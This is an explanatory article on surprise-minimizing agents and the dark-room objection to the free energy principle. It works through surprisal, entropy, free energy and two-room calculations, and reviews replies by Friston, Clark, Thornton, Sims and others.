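# Surprise-minimizing agents and the dark-room problem

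## What surprise means for an agent that predicts

A surprise-minimizing agent is an organism, robot or program that acts to make its observations probable under its own model of what it will observe. According to a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, brains work by predicting their sensory input and reducing the prediction error. In machine learning, researchers have built agents that earn reward for staying in familiar situations. Both lines of work face the dark-room problem, the objection that an agent seeking only predictability could apparently find a dark, unchanging place and do nothing there. The force of the objection depends on what "surprise" measures and on what the agent can change.

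### Surprisal and entropy

Surprise, in this literature, is a number that a model attaches to an observation. If the model gave the observation probability P, then

surprisal = −log₂ P

and the unit is the bit. Take a lamp that an agent looks at once a minute. The lamp is off half of the time, white a quarter of the time, and red or blue an eighth of the time each. To an agent that knows these frequencies, finding the lamp off carries 1 bit of surprise, white carries 2 bits, and red or blue carries 3. An event the model holds certain carries 0 bits, and the number grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A shuffled pack of cards gives a feeling for the scale. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), learning that someone sees a card is worth nothing, learning which card it is comes to 5.7 bits, and learning the order of the whole pack comes to 225.6.

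Many papers use the natural logarithm instead, which changes only the unit (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits). For continuous quantities such as temperature, a probability density replaces the probability.

Readers keep confusing surprise as a quantity with the psychological state, so Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) write "surprisal" throughout *The free energy principle for action and perception*. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) also distinguish surprise from novelty. Something is novel if the observer has no memory of encountering it, and surprising if it differs from what the observer expected. An old friend who turns up in a foreign city is therefore surprising but not novel.

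The amount of surprise also depends on the agent's model, not just the observation. A red lamp has a surprise of 3 bits for the agent above and 0 bits for an agent certain that the lamp is always red. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* applies this to living things, whose models, and therefore what counts as surprising, differ between species and between individuals.

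Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution measured against itself. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the formula

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. For the lamp this is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Shannon showed that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and that for a given number of outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely. Four equally likely colours would give 2 bits.

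### The two parts of average surprise

An agent's model may be wrong about the lamp, and then its average surprise is no longer the lamp's entropy. Write p(x) for how often outcome x really occurs and m(x) for the probability the model gives it. For every outcome,

−log m(x) = −log p(x) + log [p(x)/m(x)]

and averaging both sides over what really happens gives

average surprise = H(p) + D(p‖m).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches reality. Average surprise is therefore the entropy of what happens plus the mismatch between that and the model's predictions. The two can change independently, as the lamp example shows.

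| Lamp and model | Entropy | Mismatch | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp runs freely; model expects four equally likely outcomes | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Lamp runs freely; model knows the true frequencies | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Agent holds the lamp off; model still expects the free-running lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent holds the lamp on blue; model still expects the free-running lamp | 0 | 3 | 3 |
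| Agent holds the lamp off; model has come to expect this | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can only watch cannot get its average surprise below 1.75 bits. It can correct its model, but the environment sets the entropy of its input, a point *A Measure of Information Available for Inference* makes in general form. An agent that can also act can do better, because its sensory signals depend partly on its actions and it can use them to lower the signals' entropy. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) rest their theory of behaviour on this possibility.

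The bottom row of the table is a small version of the dark room. The blue lamp is just as monotonous as the lamp that stays off, but it surprises the agent more than the free-running lamp did for as long as the model does not adapt. Whether monotony reduces surprise therefore depends on where the model comes from and whether it can change.

### Generative models and variational free energy

The lamp example is simple because the agent sees everything that matters. Usually an observation has causes that the agent cannot see, so the agent needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) illustrates this with a farmer who sees crop yields and wants to know how good the soil is. The farmer's model combines a prior (how common good soil is) with a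 likelihood (what harvest each kind of soil tends to give). Bayes' rule then turns an observed harvest into a revised probability that the soil is good, called the posterior.

To find the surprise of the harvest itself, the farmer has to add up its probability over every kind of soil that could have produced it. With two kinds that is trivial. With many interacting causes the sum can become unmanageable, since, as Buckley and colleagues note, the number of calculations may grow exponentially with the number of states. Variational free energy is a way round the sum. Let x be the observation, z the hidden cause, m(x, z) the generative model and q(z) the agent's current belief about the cause, which may be only a rough guess. Then

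F = Σ q(z) log [q(z)/m(x, z)]

where the sum runs over causes z, weighted by the agent's own belief. The agent already has everything in this formula. Because m(x, z) equals m(z|x) times m(x), it splits into

F = −log m(x) + D(q(z)‖m(z|x)).

The left part is the surprise of the observation. The right part is the divergence between the agent's belief and the exact Bayesian posterior. Since a divergence cannot be negative, the free energy F is never smaller than the surprise and is therefore an upper bound on it. F equals the surprise when the belief is exactly the posterior. Free energy is named for its formal resemblance to a quantity in thermodynamics, energy minus a multiple of entropy, but Gottwald and Braun stress that the two quantities have different motivations.

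Suppose that in the farmer's model, three fields in four have good soil, good soil gives a rich harvest with probability ¾, and poor soil does so with probability ¼. The harvest turns out to be poor. This had probability ⅜ under the model, so its surprise is 1.42 bits, and the correct posterior for good soil is ½. While the farmer still holds the old belief of ¾, free energy is 1.60 bits. Revising the belief to ½ lowers free energy to its minimum of 1.42 bits, which equals the surprise.

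The surprise of the poor harvest stayed at 1.42 bits throughout, while the upper bound fell to that value. For this reason, *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* objects in an appendix to the common statement that minimizing free energy also minimizes surprise. In general, minimizing free energy minimizes only an upper bound on surprise.

### Changing beliefs and changing the world

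To get surprise below 1.42 bits, the farmer needs a different harvest or a different model. If the farmer fertilizes the field and reaps a rich harvest next year, that observation has probability ⅝ under the old model and carries 0.68 bits. If the farmer instead does nothing, watches ten poor harvests go by and concludes that the local soil is mostly bad, an eleventh will carry little surprise. Researchers usually call revising a belief about a present cause "perception" and the slower revision of the model "learning". Both leave the field as it is, whereas action changes it.

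Buckley and colleagues work out what perception and action look like when noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the belief concentrates on a single best guess. Free energy then reduces, apart from a constant, to a sum of squared prediction errors:

F ≈ εₓ²/(2σₓ) + ε_z²/(2σ_z) + ½ ln(σₓσ_z).

Here εₓ is the gap between the observation and the value predicted from the best guess, ε_z is the gap between the best guess and the model's prior expectation, and σₓ and σ_z are the model's variances for these two gaps. The formula shows why authors often use "surprise" and "prediction error" interchangeably. An error counts for more when its variance is small, which affects the choice between revising a belief and acting.

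Friston and colleagues demonstrated how action can reduce surprise with a simulated agent whose generative model described its own motion as a Lorenz attractor, a looping path from chaos theory. Nothing in the simulated environment moved like that, and without action or outside forces the agent's state decayed to zero. But the expectation had a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so the agent could not remove the discrepancy by revising its belief. Instead, it acted to move itself around the loop. Its path hardly changed when the researchers pushed it with an outside force, but when they repeated the push with action switched off, it wandered around its resting point. The agent did not discover the looping motion, since the researchers wrote it into the model, but the simulation shows that a firmly held prediction can work as a motor command.

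### Predictive processing, the free energy principle and active inference

Three bodies of theory use these tools, and their claims differ in scope. Predictive processing is a hypothesis about how brains are organized. It holds that they work mainly by predicting their input and reducing the prediction error. In the usual version, higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the mismatch, and the higher levels then adjust.

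The free energy principle is broader. Its originator, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, claims that any system that persists behaves as if it minimizes variational free energy. The argument in the 2009 paper begins with the narrow range of states an organism must keep to if it is to survive, as a fish keeps to water. A distribution concentrated on few states has low entropy, so the organism must keep its entropy low against forces that would scatter it. The entropy it can influence is that of its sensory signals, which equals its average surprise over a long enough life, if time averages match probabilities. Since the organism cannot compute surprise, it minimizes free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise.

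Friston and colleagues acknowledge that low sensory entropy is necessary but not sufficient. They also assume that natural selection has given the organism senses that report its condition well, and that the organism uses them. Without that assumption, an animal could keep its sensory entropy low by shutting its eyes, whatever was happening to its body. The argument also equates average surprise with entropy, which is correct only if the probabilities used to score the signals match the frequencies with which the signals occur. When the organism's model differs from its actual life, average surprise again includes the mismatch term.

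Active inference uses the free energy principle to explain perception and action. An organism perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit its sensory signals, and it acts to make those signals match its predictions. Some of these predictions work as goals, such as the body temperature the organism expects to have. Variational free energy concerns observations already received, so active inference scores plans with a related quantity, expected free energy, which *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) defines over future states and unobserved data.

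### Reinforcement learning and the opposite reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, uses different terms to describe behaviour. A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as the arrangement of blocks in Tetris. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called its observation. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is the rule that selects actions based on what the agent observes. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward, often with later rewards counting for less.

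Friston and colleagues presented their theory as an alternative to reward, specifying good behaviour by a distribution over desired states. But this kind of objective can also be written as a reward. A learning algorithm works the same way wherever its reward comes from, so a designer can set the reward for each state s to log m(s), the logarithm of the probability that some model m assigns to s. An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards minimizes its total surprise. The designer still has to choose m, and can either fix it in advance so that it encodes goals or let the agent fit it to whatever has happened so far. In the second case, the reward for the lamp being off grows the longer it stays off.

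A novelty-seeking reward reverses the sign, rewarding the agent for reaching states that are unfamiliar or that its model predicted badly. Its known failure, the "noisy TV", is the reverse of the dark room: the agent fixes on a screen of random static, which stays unpredictable however long it watches. Static has high entropy but need not involve any mismatch, since even a model that correctly predicts a random distribution of dots cannot predict each frame. Barto and colleagues describe an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber and co-workers that instead rewards the agent according to how much an observation changes its beliefs. The agent then gets no further reward from a region once it has learned what it can there, and none from a region with no regularities to learn.

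## The dark-room objection

The objection began with a footnote in Mumford (1992), *On the Computational Architecture of the Neocortex II*. The paper proposed an early version of predictive processing, in which predictions pass down the cortex and errors pass back up. If the predictions were perfect, apart from the expected noise, the cells that carry errors upwards would stop firing. Mumford compared this state to Nirvana, where "nothing surprises you and new stimuli cause the merest ripple in your consciousness". *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) credits the footnote as the original formulation of the dark-room problem, though "as an observation, not an objection".

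Mumford's model of the cortex dealt only with perception. A brain that only perceives cannot choose quieter surroundings, so Nirvana was at worst an odd ideal. It became a problem once theorists, especially Friston, claimed that action also serves to reduce surprise, because an animal that can move could reduce surprise by looking for a place where nothing happens.

### From the footnote to the dialogue

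Thornton (2010), in *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, an early criticism of Friston's theory that did not mention dark rooms, asked where an agent's model comes from. Friston had written that systems that can match their internal structure to the causal structure of their environment attain a tighter bound on surprise. Thornton found this circular, because an agent could form the matching structure only if it already had it. He also doubted that free energy explained anything that surprise did not. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, answered that prior beliefs settle ambiguous input, that learning and natural selection shape the model, and that an agent can compute its free energy but not its surprise.

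Two years later, Friston and Thornton returned to the question with Andy Clark in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which calls the dark room a recurrent puzzle raised by critics. They wrote the paper as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark), modeled on the prologue to Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity.

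Thornton imagines turning up for a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. His surprise falls if he reinterprets the event as an athletics meeting. But the fall depends on which interpretation supplies the probabilities, so surprise reduction cannot also explain where interpretations come from. Theorists could avoid this problem by dropping interpretation and using the raw frequencies of the agent's sensory data as the probabilities, but then the agent's best policy is to block out its senses or go to the nearest dark room and stay there. Thornton therefore sees a dilemma. The hypothesis that agents minimize surprise is true by definition if theorists may credit the agent with any interpretation they like. Without interpretations the hypothesis has content, but it predicts very stupid animals.

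Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to the agent's model, and that a dark-room agent can exist only if some creature can survive indefinitely in the dark. Cave-dwelling animals have evolved to do so. He concedes that this argument is a tautology and calls it deliberate, comparing it to the one in natural selection, where an animal exists because it is fit and is fit because it exists.

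Clark accepts that creatures like us are not drawn to dark rooms, but he partly shares Thornton's complaint, because a principle that fits both the cave beetle and the explorer leaves most of the human mind unexplained. In summing up, he shifts the focus to how we became such creatures. He also warns against confusing informational surprise with surprise in the everyday sense. When someone faces a pink elephant, the percept that best minimizes informational surprise may be "pink elephant", even though a pink elephant is a very surprising thing to see.

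### The premises and who denies them

Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. The agent acts to minimize surprise, and for no other reason.
2. A dark room offers less surprise than any other place the agent can reach.
3. So the agent should go to a dark room and stay there.
4. Animals do not do this.

It follows that animals are not agents of this kind. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, argues that the predicted behaviour would be absurd, because a place with no stimuli also has no food or mates, and a creature that settled there would starve without leaving offspring.

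Some writers give up the claim that agents act only to minimize surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, restates the objection and concludes that "there's more to life than that". A more technical version of this response adds habits that an animal acquires by trial and error, without any model of what causes its rewards. On such a mixed theory, reward draws the animal out of the dark room. Sims thinks few predictive-processing theorists will want this, since the theory's main attraction is that it explains perception and action by a single mechanism. He also doubts that the existing mixed theories are really mixed. In Clark's, a higher-level model controls when habit can take over, and in a related proposal even a habit depends on a simple prediction that a certain response follows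 a certain stimulus. In both cases surprise minimization still drives everything, so the objection returns.

Most defenders instead deny that the dark room offers the least surprise. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, attribute the whole problem to a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means, and *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* calls the objection often repeated but easily dismissed. Others answer it with expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to plans. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* does so, but still gives the familiar reason that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. Expected free energy also gives weight to what the agent would learn from a plan. A theorist who relies on that part has changed the first premise,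 because the agent no longer chooses by surprise alone.

The second premise can also be false because of the environment. If disorder grows wherever the agent goes unless the agent works to limit it, the agent has no quiet room to reach, whatever it expects. Friston's cave dwellers are exceptions to the claim that animals do not live in dark rooms, but the theory must still explain the behavior of all the other animals.

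### Two rooms

A small calculation shows where the objection gets its force. In the dark room the agent always makes the same observation. In the lively room it makes one of eight equally likely observations at each moment. An agent that measures surprise against what it actually experiences in each room, and has been there long enough to learn the frequencies, gets

dark room: −log₂ 1 = 0 bits per observation

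lively room: −log₂ ⅛ = 3 bits per observation.

Over a hundred observations, the totals are 0 and 300 bits. Learning cannot close the gap, because the 3 bits per observation are all entropy. This is Thornton's agent without an interpretation, and the second premise is true of it.

The agent also has to reach the dark room. If the only way there is a corridor that takes one step to cross and offers 32 equally likely observations, crossing it carries 5 bits of surprise. An agent that considers only its next observation stays in the lively room, where it expects 3 bits. An agent that looks two observations ahead leaves, because staying would total 6 bits, while crossing and then sitting in the dark would total 5. The conclusion that the agent should go to the dark room therefore assumes some foresight as well as the first two premises.

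Real agents may not keep separate books for each room. Let the agent keep one table of frequencies for everything it has seen, and let it spend a share p of its time in the dark. Once the table has settled, its average surprise is

h(p) + 3(1 − p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The term h(p) is the uncertainty about which room the next observation will come from.

| Share of time in the dark room | Average surprise (bits) |
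|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1/9 | 3.17 |
| 0.29 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.50 |
| 9/10 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 |

Permanent darkness is still the best policy, but an agent that began in the lively room and changed its habits only slightly at a time would at first increase its average surprise by moving towards it. Visits to the dark add a ninth possible observation, and average surprise rises until all nine are equally common, peaking at log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, when the agent spends a ninth of its time in the dark. Such an agent could stay in the lively room for good without valuing liveliness. So even on Thornton's bare assumptions, what the agent does may depend on where it starts and how it searches.

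### Darkness, idleness and death

The name "dark room" covers three kinds of failure, and an agent can show one without the others. It may seek out monotonous input, do nothing, or end its own existence.

In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton imagines camera robots, or "cambots", meant to film a football match from good angles. They all minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture. One robot judges pixels by the image's own statistics, finds blobs ordinary, and does nothing. Another judges them by the texture of neighbouring pixels and finds a patch without texture improbable, so it wanders the stadium until it comes to a back room with a tartan flag, which is close to the checkerboard it finds least surprising. This is the robot's dark room, but the robot had to work to get there, and the room has a pattern in it. A third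 tries to sharpen the edges of the blob and crashes into a barrier. The last understands football, recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and runs away. The rule "minimize surprise" favors none of these robots over the others. Clark points out in reply that natural selection would, if only robots that behaved in certain ways survived to reproduce.

Summing rewards over an episode can give the agent a separate incentive to end the episode early. If the reward is log-probability and each step in the lively room earns −3, an agent that must stay there for a hundred steps gets −300, while one that can end the episode after a single step gets −3. Adding 4 to every reward removes this incentive, because each step in the lively room then earns +1 and quitting early loses reward. The agent still prefers the dark room, which now earns +4 a step, because its reward remains 3 higher than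 the lively room's.

An animal that starves in a dark room first feels hunger and thirst, which are also signals its brain receives. Whether these signals are surprising depends on what the animal predicted about food. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a blog post, describes the worst case, a creature in a quiet corner whose predictions "of darkness and silence and lack of food" all come true.

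### Sims's three concerns

The failures above are kinds of behaviour, but Sims divides the objection itself into three concerns, which he calls the negative problem, the positive problem and the problem of triviality.

The negative problem is that minimizing surprise seems to mean minimizing stimulation. This assumes that any stimulus is at least slightly surprising because it changes the organism's state. A theorist can reject this assumption by holding that animals expect the stimuli of their usual habitat, in which case silence may surprise them.

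This answer does not solve the positive problem. An animal that wants only what it expects has no evident reason to play, explore or profit from a windfall. Sims quotes Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether a wolf that eats deer because its ancestors did would respond to a sudden glut of deer by eating only its customary amount. What is probable for an animal can differ from what is good for it, and that difference is hard to express in a theory that replaces desires with predictions. Schwartenbeck and colleagues similarly distinguish the question of why agents avoid an impoverished environment, which they think is easy to answer, from the question of why agents actively explore.

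Later critics have concentrated on this lack of desires. In *Predictive Processing*, a short comment on Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone's restatement of the problem that year, Klein (2020) writes that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe the position as anti-Humean, after David Hume, who held that belief cannot move anyone to act without desire. They call the dark room the main intuition pump (a thought experiment meant to draw out a judgement) for the challenge that the theory cannot explain motivation without desires. If they are right, the dispute is less about whether people would in fact sit in the dark than about what motivates people to act at all.

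The problem of triviality arises when a theorist answers the wolf example by saying that evolution has given wolves a deeper expectation of being well fed. A theorist could posit a suitable expectation for any behaviour, so the theory would rule nothing out. This is one side of Thornton's dilemma. Sims argues that the usual answer to each concern exposes the theory to the next. Mixed theories avoid these concerns by letting reward drive some actions, but they give up the single mechanism. A theory of perception alone also avoids them, since it makes no claim about why animals act.

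### Do people avoid monotony?

Psychologists have tested something close to the premise that animals do not seek out dark rooms, using people as subjects. *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954) reports an experiment at McGill University in Montreal in which 22 male college students received $20 a day, well above what they could normally earn, to lie on a comfortable bed around the clock, getting up only to eat and use the toilet. The cubicle was lit, but translucent goggles let through only a diffuse glow. Gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled touch, and a foam pillow and the hum of fans masked sounds. The students slept a good deal at first. Later they grew bored and irritable, and they sang, whistled, talked to themselves and tapped their cuffs together. Few would stay longer than two or three days.

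The students were fed throughout, so hunger cannot explain why they left. This counts against the view that only hunger drives an animal out of the dark room. Their tapping and singing also look like attempts to add variety to the input. But the cubicle deprived them of company and free movement as well as variety, and the study does not show which of these they missed most. It also does not show which premise of the objection is false. The students may have wanted information for its own sake, or a life full of variety may have taught them to expect more of it. If their expectations had adapted quickly, the cubicle should have become easier to bear with time, but it became harder. The second explanation could still hold if their expectations were too firm to change in two days.

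Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just Think*, used much shorter periods. In most of their eleven studies, people sat alone with only their thoughts for six to fifteen minutes, and they typically did not enjoy it. In one study, participants received a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent fifteen minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed it at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times. At least once, these 18 people preferred a familiar unpleasant event to no event. But the other 24 never pressed the button, and nobody had anything pleasanter to do. The result therefore cannot separate an aversion to monotony from curiosity about the button.

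## The reply from prior expectations

Friston replies that a dark room is a surprising place for most animals to be, and most defenders have adopted this answer. He is denying the second premise, that a dark room offers less surprise than any other place the agent can reach. Evolution and an animal's own learning shape the model that determines what surprises it, so the model reflects the kind of life that keeps such an animal alive. For humans, that life includes food, warmth and light. A person in a cold, dark, empty room therefore keeps receiving observations that are improbable under the model, and has to leave to minimize surprise.

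Friston and colleagues gave a short version of this reply in 2009. They reported that their friends and colleagues, on first hearing the theory, always objected that they should then close their eyes or go to a dark room and stay there. They partly accept this, calling it "a nice description of going to bed". But nobody can stay in bed indefinitely, because dehydration or low blood sugar eventually sets in, and those are surprising states. This version depends on the world as well as the model, since it assumes that no situation stays comfortable forever. Later versions rely more on the model.

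### Entropy with and without a model

In the 2012 dialogue by Friston, Thornton and Clark, Friston distinguishes H(s), the entropy of the sensory signals, from H(s|m), the average surprise of those signals to an agent m that predicts them. A dark room minimizes H(s), but the theory is about H(s|m), which also depends on the agent. A dark room is therefore unsurprising only to an agent that evolution or development has fitted to live there. Friston compares other agents to a football fan who arrives for a match and is surprised to find the ground empty, even though an empty ground provides very little sensory variety.

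Schwartenbeck and colleagues drew the same distinction a year later in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*. They write H[S] for long-term surprise over states as such and H[S|m] for long-term surprise given a specific generative model. The dark room has "maximally predictable sensory input" but is still a highly surprising state because its occupant feels starved and deprived of stimulation.

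Someone trained in information theory might misread H[S|m] as the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which is the same whichever room the agent sits in. In the reply, it means the average of −log m(s) over the states that actually occur, which, as with the lamp, is entropy plus mismatch. In a dark room the entropy is zero, but the mismatch is large for a creature that expects daylight. The two readings agree if states occur with the probabilities the model gives them, which they do not when that creature is shut in a dark room.

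### The two rooms with a fixed model

Suppose the agent in the two-room example now has a fixed model. It gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among the eight observations of the lively room. The costs become

dark room: −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits per observation

lively room: −log₂ (0.99/8) = 3.01 bits per observation.

Over a hundred observations, the total surprise is 664 bits in the dark room and 301 bits in the lively room. For the agent that measured surprise against its actual experience in each room, the totals were 0 and 300. The lively room's total is almost unchanged, but the dark room's is now much higher, and all of it comes from the mismatch between the agent's model and what it observes. Because the model is fixed, the hundredth dark observation is as surprising as the first.

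Which room the agent prefers depends on the probability d that the model gives to darkness. Each lively observation then has probability (1 − d)/8, and the dark room is cheaper when

d > (1 − d)/8, that is, when d > 1/9.

| Probability of darkness in the model | Dark room (bits) | Lively room (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 3.01 |
| 1/9 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
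| 9/10 | 0.15 | 6.32 |

An agent that expects mostly light may still stay in the dark, because it leaves only if darkness is less probable than the typical individual observation in the lively room. If d = 0.2, light is four times as probable as darkness, but each lively observation has a probability of only 0.1. Darkness then has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, against 3.3 for each lively observation, so the agent stays in the dark for good. The threshold for d also falls as the lively room becomes more varied. If the room offers 1,000 equally likely observations and d stays at 0.01, each lively observation has a surprisal of 9.98 bits, and the agent again stays in the dark.

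Real animals may meet this condition more easily than the example suggests, because they can predict from context. Much of what a person sees in a lit room follows from what was there a moment ago, so each new glimpse is fairly probable. Context also affects how surprising darkness is. Suppose a model gives each of the first eight hours after lights-out a probability of 0.9 of being dark, and each later hour a probability of 0.01. Eight dark hours then produce 1.2 bits of surprise in total, and every dark hour after that adds 6.6 bits.

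A fixed model has its own problem, however, because an agent that minimizes average surprise under it should seek out the single most probable observation and stay with it. Suppose darkness still has probability 0.01, a meal has 0.19, and the other seven lively observations share the remaining 0.80. If the agent can keep the meal in front of it permanently, its surprise is 2.4 bits per observation, compared with an average of 3.0 in the lively room. It would avoid the dark room but choose another monotonous situation. To prevent this, Schwartenbeck and colleagues score a plan by the divergence between the distribution of outcomes it is expected to produce and the distribution in the agent's model. The endless meal still scores 2.4 bits, while the lively room scores 0.04 because its mixture of observations nearly matches the model. But this score equals average surprise minus the entropy of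 the outcomes, so the agent is no longer minimizing surprise alone.

### Hunger, bats and the comfortable room

The surprising observation can come from the agent's body rather than from the darkness. Suppose the agent's model gives darkness a probability of ½, so that the agent would stay in the dark room if sight were its only sense. Now add a stomach signal that, whatever the lighting, has a probability of 0.99 of reading "fed" and 0.01 of reading "starving" under the model. If the model treats the two signals as independent, their surprises add up. The total surprise is 1.0 bit for being in the dark and fed, 4.0 bits for being in the lively room and fed, and 7.6 bits for being in the dark and starving. The agent therefore stays in the dark until it starves, and then has a reason to go where the food is. Sun and Firestone describe the same process in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive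 Brain*, where predictions of a full belly become "falser and falser" until the agent has to leave and fulfil them.

Hunger can send the agent to the lively room only if its model also represents that there is food there. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make the general point in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, using body temperature. For a human, a reading near 37 °C is expected, and 29 °C or 41 °C would be very surprising. To avoid such readings, a person has to predict what moving into the shade will do. A mouse has to look further ahead and, before it senses any bird of prey, avoid places where one could see it.

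A human's model gives long darkness a low probability, so both darkness and hunger make a person leave the dark room. A bat's model may give darkness a high probability, in which case only hunger makes the bat leave, as when it roosts in a cave and flies out to feed. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* links such expectations to what animal-learning theorists call drives and goals, and suggests that evolution shapes an initial set while experience adds others.

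Some defenders think these bodily demands answer the whole objection. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's view that "our expected states are determined by what it takes to maintain homeostasis", which means keeping the body's internal conditions within livable limits. On this view, the objection misreads the principle, which is about keeping the organism in its expected states on average and in the long run. A dark room lowers free energy only until the body needs food.

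Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a dark room with a drip that has the right electrolyte balance, a thermostat and equipment for the other bodily functions. They call it the Homeostatic Room. If expected states are just healthy bodily states, a surprise-minimizer should be happy there forever, but they think a person would be unlikely to stay. The McGill experiment comes close to testing this, since the students were fed and comfortable and most still left within days. The reply therefore cannot rely on hunger alone, at least for humans.

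A defender can add expectations unrelated to hunger, such as a general expectation that the world keeps changing. This would make any long period of sameness improbable, even a comfortable one. Sun and Firestone also consider expectations about which friends people will see and which hikes they will take, and accept that these might get a surprise-minimizer out of the Homeostatic Room. Each added expectation makes the reply more successful but also easier to criticize as trivial.

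### Agents without preferences

The reply does not apply to every agent the formalism can describe. Bruineberg and colleagues show that the state in which free energy is lowest depends on whether the agent has preferences, meaning prior probabilities that favour some observations over others. An agent that can only perceive minimizes free energy by finding the most likely causes of its input. An agent that can act but has no preferences also chooses actions that reduce ambiguity, the uncertainty about what it will observe given the state it is in. It behaves like a scientist testing hypotheses. An agent with preferences minimizes free energy by acting to bring about the observations it prefers.

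They illustrate the change with a hot shower. The best explanation of a person's sensations may be that the water is too hot. An agent without preferences could stop at that explanation. But a person does not expect to stand under painfully hot water, so the situation is still surprising even though it is well explained, and the person reaches for the tap. Bruineberg and colleagues compare an agent that acts on such expectations to a "crooked scientist" who makes the world confirm a prediction instead of testing it.

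The preference-free agent has no such reason to leave a dark room. Ambiguity there is zero, because the agent observes darkness whatever the room contains. It might still leave if its score also rewarded learning, but that would be a separate part of the score. Friston's reply therefore requires a model with the right preferences as well as the mathematics of free energy.

In the paper's own simulations, the researchers gave the agent its goals from the start, so it did not learn them from experience. It had to reach a target square on an eight-by-eight grid while avoiding black squares, and it could see a square's colour only by standing on it. Over repeated trials it learned which squares were black, and from the fourth trial on it followed a clear path.

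### Godfrey-Smith's restatement

Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the objection again in his 2024 book *Living on Earth*. He writes that anyone who really wanted to smooth the flow of sensation would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. He argues that perception and action must have some further point, because this choice has limited appeal and is a biological dead end.

The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh quotes this passage in his review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* and argues that the criticism does not apply to the free energy principle. He says surprise is relative to a model, so we must work out case by case what an agent minimizes. Human models include a preference for light over darkness. Lundh adds that people accept more uncertainty in the short term to reduce it later. This is a different defence because it depends on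 the value of information.

Lundh's main answer deals with the limited appeal of the dark room better than it deals with the dead end. If people avoid dark rooms because evolution gave them models that favour light, then survival and reproduction explain why they have those models, and surprise relative to the model explains only what they do next. Godfrey-Smith could accept this and still hold that there is more to life than reducing surprise. Lundh's review also gives Godfrey-Smith some support. It quotes the textbook's statement that a model "must also specify the preferred conditions for the agent's existence", and Lundh takes the textbook to recognize that values should not be reduced to beliefs, because prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. Lundh also doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about how likely its preferred states are.

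In a later commentary on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Godfrey-Smith (2026) goes further, arguing that smooth sensory flow does not always indicate whether an action was effective, and that acting effectively sometimes means embracing uncertainty. In his view, action does not serve prediction and perception, and "the functional relationship runs in the other direction". For example, an insect that dies before its eggs hatch never senses whether it laid them in a good place. A defender of surprise minimization can reply that the insect's model favours the right kind of leaf, so laying eggs elsewhere would be surprising. But the model then stands in for consequences the insect will never observe, and natural selection is again needed to explain why the model is a good one.

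### Preferences that experience does not wash out

Friston's football fan stops being surprised by the empty ground after realizing that the match is tomorrow and adopting a new model. This adjustment is sensible for the fan, but an occupant who adjusts to a dark room in the same way has no further reason to leave it. The reply therefore needs preferences that persist despite contrary experience.

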